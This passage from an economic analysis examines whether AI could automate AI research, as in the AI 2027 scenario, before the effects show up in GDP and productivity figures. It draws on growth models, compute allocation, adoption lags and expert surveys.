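Kokotajlo gave no evidence for the 30%, and he did not account for how long automation takes. If AI did a tenth of all tasks and the people it replaced did the remaining work equally well, output would be about 11% higher. Spread over three years, that would add roughly 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, long before AI reached 30%. His reply holds only if AI passes quickly from a small share of tasks to a large one, or if companies leave most of its abilities unused.

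The last objection was that major commercial uses of AI would probably come before the point of no return, so the lack of them was at least some evidence against short timelines. The objector suggested watching the value of AI companies instead of GDP. Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of the leading AI projects was a "significantly better proxy", though he did not say how much the lack of commercial uses should count against short timelines.

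*AI 2027* uses this concession by forecasting a trillion-dollar valuation for OpenBrain while barely mentioning GDP. Share prices can rise years before AI changes the economy because investors pay for the profits they expect. Those expectations can be wrong, so a boom in AI shares is weaker evidence for short timelines than a boom in output would be.

### What AI 2027 has to add

Kokotajlo showed in 2020 that people could lose control of AI before growth rises, by listing ways this could happen. He called his arguments inconclusive at the time, but in his later review for LessWrong he said that the point of no return would probably come first. His list doesn't establish that this is probable, because he didn't estimate how likely any of the routes was, and someone could write an equally long list of ways for AI to raise growth early.

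The 2020 argument also differs from the claim in *AI 2027* because it is about losing control rather than automating research. In one of Kokotajlo's routes, AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that society can no longer solve AI safety problems. That could happen without AI automating research. AI could also automate research while people stayed in control, as they do in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending.

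To get from the essay to the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors must assume that AI will learn to do research before it learns most other work. They must also assume that the models sold in the meantime will have too little effect to show up in national figures, and the weakness of the 30% reply matters most for this second assumption.

Above all, they depend on progress after the superhuman coder being as fast as it is in the scenario. If the point of no return in the race ending is the committee's vote in October 2027, GDP first comes up in the story only two months later, so growth would have to start only a little earlier to come before the vote.

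## How could AI speed up its own research while GDP barely moves?

A lab can put a better model to work on its own research as soon as the model is ready. GDP changes only when people produce more goods and services that statisticians count. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a model that separates the two. It divides AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help researchers find better algorithms, and broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating by itself if:

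a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of narrow abilities on that discovery, and c is the effect of better algorithms on narrow abilities. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. With the invented values a = 0.3, b = 0.4 and c = 2, the sum a + bc is 1.1. Each 1% improvement in algorithms then raises the rate of discovery by 1.1%, so progress speeds up.

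The condition doesn't include broad abilities, so algorithmic progress could accelerate while economic output did not. Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division between broad abilities and skill at improving algorithms a strong simplification, because an AI that is good at improving algorithms would probably also be good at mathematics and other kinds of programming, which people pay for. The model shows that the combination is possible, but how likely it is depends on some fairly ordinary numbers.

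### The size of AI research

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That is about 0.17% of the roughly $30 trillion US GDP, and it includes the computers that serve OpenAI's customers. If all five leading labs spent as much, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be only 0.8% of GDP.

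The research staff are an even smaller part of the economy. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Suppose there are 10,000 and each costs $1 million a year. An AI that doubled their output would add $10 billion of research a year, or 0.03% of GDP.

Even that gain might not appear in GDP figures. Statisticians count a company's in-house research as investment, but because nobody buys it, they value it mainly by what the company spent. A lab that made ten times as much progress on the same budget would therefore add about as much to measured GDP as before.

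### What a tenfold speed-up means

The progress multiplier compares a lab's algorithmic progress with and without AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) specifies that the lab without AI can't use any AI developed after 2024, and that neither lab gets much more computing power.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, but only the algorithmic half of AI progress speeds up:

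total speed = (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 1) = 5.5 times normal

*AI 2027* rounds this to about 5. The same sum for other months gives:

| Month in 2027 | Multiplier | Total speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 2 |
| March | 4 | 2.5 |
| June | 10 | 5.5 |
| September | 50 | 25.5 |

The multiplier is much lower than the increase in coding speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. If coding took up half of a project's time, even instant coding could only double its pace. They reach five by adding other gains, such as more freedom to choose which projects come first. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

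A higher multiplier brings forward the date on which a given AI exists. It says nothing about who gets to use that AI.

### Chips that don't serve customers

A chip that runs an experiment can't answer a customer's question at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates how the leading company divides its computing power, in percent:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Q2 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
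| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 6 | 21 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 20 | 23 | 22 |
| Training | 40 | 40 | 27 | 20 |

(Monitoring the AIs takes up the rest. The scenario itself puts experiments at 25% in June 2027, slightly more than the forecast does.)

Running the AI researchers takes little computing power. In June, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power. It doesn't run more because it already can't run enough experiments to keep all its researchers busy.

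Customers' share of the company's computing power falls by more than half between 2026 and the end of 2027, from a starting point of 28%. But the total almost quadruples, from the equivalent of 4 million Nvidia H100 chips to 15 million, so the amount serving customers rises from about 1.1 million to nearly 2 million. Better algorithms should also let each chip do more.

The output lost by using chips for research instead of for customers isn't huge either. The company spends $25 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2027, and 27% of that goes to experiments and AI researchers. At that rate, their share is $27 billion a year, or 0.09% of GDP. If customers would have gained five times what that computing cost, the economy loses about 0.45% of GDP.

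Other companies could make up some of the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic used a small fraction of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. *Compute Forecast* expects the leading company's share of the world total to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Diverting chips would matter more if the industry became that concentrated.

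### Models that stay inside the lab

Chan and colleagues point out that labs use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. When progress is speeding up, even a constant delay before release widens the gap between the systems labs use and the ones their customers have.

OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027 but sells nothing close to its best model until July. Using the total speeds in the table above, and assuming they stay constant until the next date, the company makes this much progress in those six months:

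(2 months × 2) + (3 months × 2.5) + (1 month × 5.5) = 17 months of ordinary progress

Because research is moving faster than normal, a six-month delay leaves customers behind by almost a year and a half of normal-speed progress, rather than six months' worth.

OpenBrain gives up revenue by delaying the release of its newer models. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs fund most of their spending with outside investment, so a lab can afford to wait if its investors agree. It can also keep selling older models. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a lab's revenue can pay for more chips and data, which improve its models and bring in more revenue, without much effect on the whole economy.

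Competition makes it harder for a lab to withhold a model, as OpenBrain finds in July. With several labs at about the same level, any of them could take customers from the others by releasing first.

### Why other businesses take longer

AI labs are unusually well placed to adopt AI because their research is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. Chan and colleagues add that the labs have unmatched data on their own work. A hospital that wants to use the same model may have to change its records system, get approval from several departments and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

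Electricity is the standard precedent for delayed productivity gains. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric motors and argued that gains can arrive late because firms first have to reorganise. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when owners rearranged the whole factory around small motors.

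Reorganising can even make productivity look worse at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. In a simple example, a firm's 100 employees produce $20 million of services a year. The firm assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, so it sells $19 million of services for the same number of working hours, and its measured productivity falls by 5%. The new procedures those five develop are valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output. The following year, all 100 employees do their usual work with the new procedures and produce $22 million of services. Measured productivity rises by almost 16% that year, although the real improvement since the start is 10%.

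If firms that produce a tenth of national output all did this in the same year, they would reduce measured productivity by about 0.5%. In practice they would start in different years, and the gains of early adopters would partly offset the losses of later ones. The dip also can't last, so a forecaster who uses the J-curve to explain weak figures has to expect unusually strong ones later.

In *AI 2027*, slow adoption mainly explains why the weaker models sold in 2025 and 2026 have little effect. But adoption later becomes extremely fast. By October 2027, only three months after Agent-3-mini goes on sale, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024.

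### What a cost saving adds to productivity

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that gives a quick way to estimate AI's effect on TFP. For small improvements in an economy with efficient markets, it comes down to:

TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving

If programming accounts for 2% of GDP and AI makes it 30% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, which would be hard to see. AI research is perhaps 0.1% of GDP, so even a 90% saving there adds only 0.09%. But a 10% saving on office work worth 20% of GDP adds 2%, or almost 0.7 points a year over three years. That would nearly double the normal rate of TFP growth.

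So the theorem predicts small effects only if businesses use AI for few tasks or save little on each. With an average saving of 20%, businesses could start using AI for tasks worth another 1.5% of GDP every year and still add only 0.3 percentage points to annual TFP growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu combined estimates of exposed tasks and cost savings in this way and found modest gains in TFP and GDP over ten years.

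The theorem is less reliable for large changes. Suppose programming becomes 90% cheaper and people don't buy much more of it. Its share of GDP falls from 2% to about 0.2%, so another 90% saving would add less than 0.2% to TFP. The tasks AI can't improve become what the economist Charles Jones calls "weak links", which hold back the rest. This is a good reason to think AI could become much better at a few things without greatly raising output.

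The theorem can also underestimate the effect of large changes. It uses current spending, so it misses products that don't exist yet, and AI might automate the weak links too. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks.

### How a building boom enters GDP

AI investment can raise GDP growth without making anyone more productive. GDP is consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports, minus imports. A $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported chips adds $10 billion to investment and $6 billion to imports. GDP therefore rises by $4 billion, the value produced in the country.

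Wang and Chen report a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion of AI-related capital spending in 2026, equivalent to 2.5% of American GDP, although not all of it happens in the United States. The effect of this spending on GDP growth depends on how much it rises from one year to the next rather than on its level. If American spending on data centres rose by $300 billion in a year and 60% of that went on imports, GDP growth would be 0.4 percentage points higher. If spending then stayed at the new level, it would add nothing to growth the following year.

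A half-empty data centre would slightly reduce total factor productivity (TFP), because it counts as capital whether or not anyone uses it. TFP is therefore a better test than GDP of whether AI is making other businesses more productive.

### A takeoff measured in months

The Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends. It revises the figure in each of the next two months and again in later annual updates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labour productivity a little later than GDP, and its TFP figure for a year normally comes out the following spring. On that schedule, the figures for *AI 2027*'s race ending would appear as follows:

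| Quarter of 2027 | Event | First GDP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | Superhuman coder in March | late April 2027 |
| Second | Multiplier reaches 10 in June | late July 2027 |
| Third | Agent-3-mini goes on sale in July | late October 2027 |
| Fourth | Superintelligence in December | late January 2028 |

The first full quarter after the release of Agent-3-mini runs from October to December, so nobody would see that quarter's GDP figure until after superintelligence existed. The 2027 figure for total factor productivity would come out even later. But publication delays don't keep the economy from growing, and anyone who was worried could look at monthly employment figures, weekly unemployment claims or companies' sales in the meantime.

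The speed of the takeoff matters more because a faster takeoff leaves the economy less time to change before superintelligence. Suppose that AI could raise output by 10% if everyone used it well, and that its use spreads evenly over ten years. It would then add about one percentage point to annual growth. After the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence in *AI 2027*, output would be only 0.75% higher than without AI, which is easy to miss. If progress were five times slower, output would be almost 4% higher.

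Some weak evidence supports a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues describe work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on the return to research effort, which must be above 1 for fully automated AI research to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are highly uncertain. If the return stayed that high and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

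Progress is much faster in *AI 2027*. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that an AI better than the best human researchers would speed up AI research 25-fold, and one vastly better than them 250-fold. In the scenario, the first arrives in August 2027 and the second in November. The measures are not identical, but a tenfold increase over 18 months would give other businesses six times as long to adopt AI as one over three months.

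Kokotajlo and Lifland are very unsure how soon superintelligence would follow the superhuman coder. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but their 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The AI Futures Project has since changed its model to include the training a lab must do before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more.

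Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this estimate rough and think the effect has been getting stronger, so it doesn't rule out a takeoff soon.

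### Which mechanisms matter most

This ranking is a judgement about how much each mechanism would contribute to AI's small effect on GDP growth if the forecasts were right. It excludes investment in data centres because that spending raises GDP growth.

| Rank | Mechanism | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow adoption outside the labs | Businesses need years to use AI well, while labs need weeks |
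| 2 | Fast takeoff | Experiments and training runs don't hold research back for long |
| 3 | Small size of AI research | AI helps research much more than it helps other work |
| 4 | Withheld models | Labs can do without the revenue, and rivals have nothing as good to sell |
| 5 | Chips diverted to research | A few labs control much of the world's computing power |
| 6 | Only half of progress speeds up | Computing power keeps supplying about half of AI progress |
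| 7 | Productivity J-curve | Firms put a lot of uncounted work into reorganising, all at about the same time |
| 8 | Publication delays | Nobody pays attention to faster indicators |

AI research is a small part of the economy, so speeding it up adds little to GDP directly. Slow adoption is a more important explanation, because the same models could be useful to millions of people in other jobs, and the small size of the labs doesn't explain why those people would gain little. Whether AI will automate research well before other work is a separate dispute.

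Withholding a model matters less to the economy when adoption is slow. A six-month delay in release has little short-term effect if customers need five years to make good use of the model, but a large one if they can put it to work within weeks. *AI 2027* assumes very quick adoption after July 2027, so withholding is probably the main reason the first half of 2027 looks normal in the scenario.

A forecaster who expects labs to sell their best models promptly can't use that explanation. But if takeoff lasts nine months, the forecaster only has to assume that adoption stays slow for less than a year, which is much easier to believe than four years of slow adoption.

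## Would AI research really be automated before much other work?

The expectation of little economic change depends on the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work. Nine months of slow adoption would keep growth normal only if AI hadn't already taken over a lot of ordinary work before those months began. If AI became able to run a research project at about the same time as it became able to do an accountant's job, employers would be using it for easier office work well before any lab had automated its research, and the effect should be visible in national economic figures.

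### The case for broad automation first

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), the research group Epoch AI argued that research would not be automated first. It was replying to AI executives such as Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who expect AI to benefit the world mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D).

Part of the argument is that R&D adds little to growth now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that private companies' R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. TFP grew by about 0.8% a year over the period and labour productivity by 1.9%. Epoch AI reckons that publicly funded research added about as much again, bringing R&D's total contribution to about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Additional equipment and buildings account for about half. Much of the rest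 comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing ideas.

The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Epoch AI estimates that 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, about five times as much as 1% more R&D does. Someone who owned an AI that could do any job would therefore earn more by hiring it out to ordinary employers than by using it for research, especially since other companies get much of the benefit of a discovery.

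Epoch AI also argues that research takes many skills besides abstract reasoning. It judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists need nothing more than abstract reasoning. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. The results were much the same when the group had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way. To replace a researcher completely, an AI would have to use ordinary software, work with other people, keep a long project on track and often handle equipment. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, many of which are easier. Epoch AI therefore expects several disruptive waves of automation before AI transforms either science or economic growth.

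The figures on R&D do little to weaken the case in *AI 2027*, and they partly support it, because they give another reason to think that faster AI research would barely show in the national figures. The most valuable use of a technology also doesn't have to come first. The argument about skills is a stronger objection, because it implies that an AI good enough to automate research would arrive in an economy that AI had already changed.

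### Why AI research may be an exception

AI researchers do nearly all of their work on computers, so AI research involves few of the physical tasks, such as preparing tissue samples, that make medical research hard to automate.

Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, partly for this reason. Their September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Those who work at the labs know more than outsiders about how research there is changing, but their employers benefit when investors believe that AI is about to improve itself.

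Training data is another reason AI research might be automated before much other work. An AI can write a program, run it against a set of tests, learn from whether it passed, and repeat this thousands of times without human help. This matters more as other data runs short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI research offers similar feedback, since an AI agent can change how a small model learns and soon measure whether it learned faster. By contrast, a biologist often has to wait for cells to grow, and a manager who reorganises a department may never find out whether it helped.

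Labs also want to get ahead of each other, a motive that Epoch AI's comparison of revenues leaves out. Epoch AI suspects that labs would make more money from agents that do ordinary office work than from AI that helps scientists make great discoveries. Even if that's true, a lab might put its own research first because it expected a year's lead to be worth more than a year's sales. But this explains only why labs would automate research early, not why other work would wait, because a coding agent that a lab builds for its own staff is also useful to every bank and retailer that employs programmers.

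Research could also speed up a great deal before AI can fully replace a researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI never takes over all the tasks in this model, but progress can still accelerate if the share that only people can do shrinks fast enough. So even if Epoch AI is right about what full automation requires, it could be wrong about what has to happen before research accelerates sharply.

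Part of the argument about skills still holds, though. AI researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try next, working with colleagues and keeping projects going for months, and lawyers, accountants and managers need the same abilities. The case for treating AI research as an exception is strong for coding and for experiments with a clear score, but much weaker for the rest of a researcher's job. It suggests that AI research would be automated before other office work, but the lead could easily be only a year or two, and AI could already be useful in many offices when that lead begins.

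### AI inside the labs and outside them

The labs' own figures suggest that they are far ahead of other employers. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved for use rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. They also report that, by Anthropic's measure, its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's R&D in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude "leads" when it does the work and people supervise only at a high level. OpenAI and Google both told them, in effect, that AI now helps with nearly all technical work.

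For the rest of the economy, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines American survey data with records of how people use Claude. It estimates that AI is in significant use for kinds of task that make up 14% of all work, but that it takes part in only about a tenth of the individual cases. By this estimate, AI takes part in about 1.4% of all work.

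| Group | Measure | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved code written by AI, May 2026 | over 80 |
| Anthropic | R&D that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26 |
| American firms | Firms using AI, late 2025 | 18 |
| American firms | Firms whose workers use generative AI in their own tasks, late 2025 | 23 |
| American economy | Work done with AI, mid-2026 (estimate) | 1.4 |

These measures aren't directly comparable, and a firm counts as using AI even if it uses very little, but the gap is still large. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

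The labs measure themselves, however, and they choose what to measure. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. It also reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily make a program better. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been very small at first, and it measures how much computing power the AI coders use rather than what they accomplish.

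Some evidence is closer to research itself. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next with its own researchers' decisions. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

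Comparing an AI lab to an average firm is also misleading, because the lab's staff are experts in AI, they get new models before anyone else, and most of them write code. Another software company would be a fairer comparison. If its programmers also leave most of their coding to AI, the figures show that coding is being automated first wherever it is done, and that AI research looks advanced because so much of it is coding. Claude's share of research leadership is better evidence than its share of code that AI research will be automated before other work, but it covers one company over five months.

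### Can the research loop keep itself going?

Even if AI does take over research first, progress may not accelerate enough to outpace changes in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index currently makes AI research about 9% more productive, below the 15% needed for acceleration to be self-sustaining.

The 15% comes from two estimates. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points to the index. Algorithmic efficiency and the labs' research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort seems to produce about 1% more efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating, those 0.065 points must therefore make research more than 1% more productive:

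1% ÷ 0.065 points ≈ 15% per point

The 9% is based on an estimate by Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

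But the threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list estimates of 2.5-fold and tenfold. The tenfold estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough, while the 2.5-fold estimate raises it to about 18%. The gain per point has probably also risen since early 2025, which an average over the whole period doesn't show.

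Tadepalli found that the result depends on much the same number. In his model, progress accelerates only if two returns are both above 1. The first measures how fast AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task, and he estimates it at 3.45. The second measures how fast AI gets more research out of the same chips, and he estimates it at 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations. It accelerated in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

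The 49% is not an overall probability, because Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that labs won't have enough computing power for experiments or training. Epoch AI considers this a serious obstacle. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, a shortage of either input eventually holds back the whole. A study of American manufacturing put it at 0.7 for labour and capital. If it is also 0.7 for researchers and experiments, and each accounts for half of research spending at the start, then even an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise research output only this much without more computing power:

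2^(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 5 times

OpenBrain's progress multiplier in *AI 2027* goes far beyond that. A defender of the scenario could answer that better researchers learn more from each experiment, so good judgement partly makes up for a lack of chips. That seems right, but nobody knows how large this effect is. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and manufacturing is a distant comparison.

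Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system whose costs come from two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process accounts for half the cost and AI makes one almost free, the system becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving.

They also think that acceleration in narrow abilities, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than acceleration in broad ones. This supports the idea that AI research would be automated first, but it poses a problem for *AI 2027*. An AI that was superb at improving its own test scores might still lack the judgement to discover a better way of learning. It would be excellent at mathematics and programming but no better than before at running a hospital. The economy would then change little for longer than *AI 2027* predicts, and the explosive growth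 it predicts for 2028 might not follow.

Chan and colleagues expect somewhat faster progress. They agree that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That is more than a year after the superhuman coder arrives in *AI 2027*, which would give other employers more time to use the models of 2026 and 2027.

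### What growth models imply before full automation

Economic models can show how much AI would raise growth while people were still doing most of the work. In 2023, Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, built an influential compute-centric model in which more computing power and better algorithms let AI do a growing share of tasks in research and the rest of the economy. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years.

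When this takeoff starts, AI can already do a fifth of all cognitive work. Suppose cognitive work makes up half of GDP and AI cuts the cost of the tasks it does by 30%. By Hulten's theorem, using AI for that whole fifth would raise TFP by 3%, about as much as it normally grows in three years. If employers used AI for only a tenth of the tasks it could do, the gain would be 0.3%, which nobody would notice. So in the model, takeoff can start with little economic change if employers are slow to adopt AI.

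In *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, investment in chips and R&D produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute determines what share of work AI can do and how many "digital workers" there are to do it. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI, so growth and automation reinforce each other from early on.

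But *GATE* has no competing labs. It assumes a single planner who chooses all investment to make consumers as well off as possible over time, and who would have no reason to hide a useful model from the public. In *AI 2027*, the first half of 2027 is quiet largely because OpenBrain is racing its rivals and keeps its best models to itself. Simulations with *GATE* can't test a forecast that depends on rivalry between labs, though they can show what an economy could gain from AI.

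Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. They set out three scenarios for the United States and gave no probabilities for them. Each scenario assumes how many tasks AI can help with, how widely people use it, how much it helps and how much of the work it does alone. The model then works out the effects on output and employment. These are the results for the start of 2030, in percent:

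| Measure | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP growth over the year | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Unemployment | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.61 |

(Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year and TFP by 1%, and unemployment would be 3.8%.)

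The last row shows that faster research contributes little. Almost all of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from AI doing ordinary office work, as Epoch AI would expect. But the model can't be used to tell whether AI research would be automated first, because it assumes the AI's abilities. If automated research is why AI improves so quickly in the extreme scenario, the model counts the benefit of that improvement under ordinary work. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate for research is probably a lower bound.

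They also found that almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. That is partly a result of how they built them, since all three start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026. Even so, the extreme scenario isn't quiet for long. Applying their formulas year by year, the share of work done with AI rises from about 2.6% to 7.5% during 2027, and the average gain on that work (in logarithms) rises from 0.5 to 0.6. They take labour's share of income as 60%, so AI's contribution to TFP growth in 2027 is roughly:

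0.6 × (0.075 × 0.6 − 0.026 × 0.5) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

TFP growth would be almost three times its normal rate. *AI 2027*'s footnote on remote work implies a similar amount of AI use by October 2027 if a fifth of jobs were remote. Anyone who accepts the footnote should therefore expect clearly above-normal TFP figures for 2027, unless the AI saves much less than Korinek and colleagues assume.

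### What economists expect if AI progresses quickly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast economic growth and the progress of AI separately. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

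All respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI researchers finish in months or days what used to take years, and AI does better than all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers. It is also as cheap and reliable as people. The descriptions covered only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how much employers would use it. Economists gave the rapid description a 14% chance of being the closest match, against 47% for the moderate one and 39% for the slow one.

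These are the median forecasts of average annual GDP growth, in percent:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The figures for 2025–29 are limited evidence about automated research. AI in the rapid scenario might not reach the abilities described until the end of 2030, after the period they cover. An average also hides a late acceleration. Growth of 2.5% for four years and 6.5% in the fifth would average 3.3%.

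The forecasts for 2045–49 avoid this problem because the AI in the rapid scenario would have existed for at least 14 years by then. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%, whereas in *AI 2027* the economy eventually triples every year. The economists agree with *AI 2027* that very capable AI could exist without much effect on growth, but most of them don't expect growth to explode later.

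The economists' reasons mostly have nothing to do with the order in which AI takes over jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists slow and uneven adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. The economists did think faster scientific research was the most likely way for AI to add to growth, a view closer to Amodei's and Hassabis's than to Epoch AI's.

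Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for an unusual interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

Karger and colleagues also looked at why experts disagree about long-run growth. Two people's forecasts can differ because they assign different probabilities to rapid AI progress, or because they expect it to affect growth differently. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 2.5% growth without it. With it, one expects 2% growth and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are then about 2.4% and 3.6%, even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

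The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, and they differed more within each group than between groups. Tom Cunningham, who led the September paper on feedback loops, had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that forecasters largely agreed about the economics and disagreed about whether transformative AI was coming. If the survey is right, two experts could both expect AI research to be automated in 2028 and still forecast very different growth in the 2030s.

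## What have the figures shown up to late 2026?

By November 2026, AI had clearly raised investment and some prices in the United States, but economists still couldn't find much effect on productivity. In a review for the Federal Reserve Board, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small effects on productivity growth and small, mixed effects on jobs, based mostly on the evidence available in June. Demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other equipment, which, together with higher software prices, raised headline inflation.

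They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh also sees no clear sign yet of the big lift many people hope for, according to Omni's *Feds tre AI-scenarier*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

### Output and productivity

American labour productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 2.1%, the same as its average since 1947. Growth was fastest in 2024, before most of today's coding agents existed.

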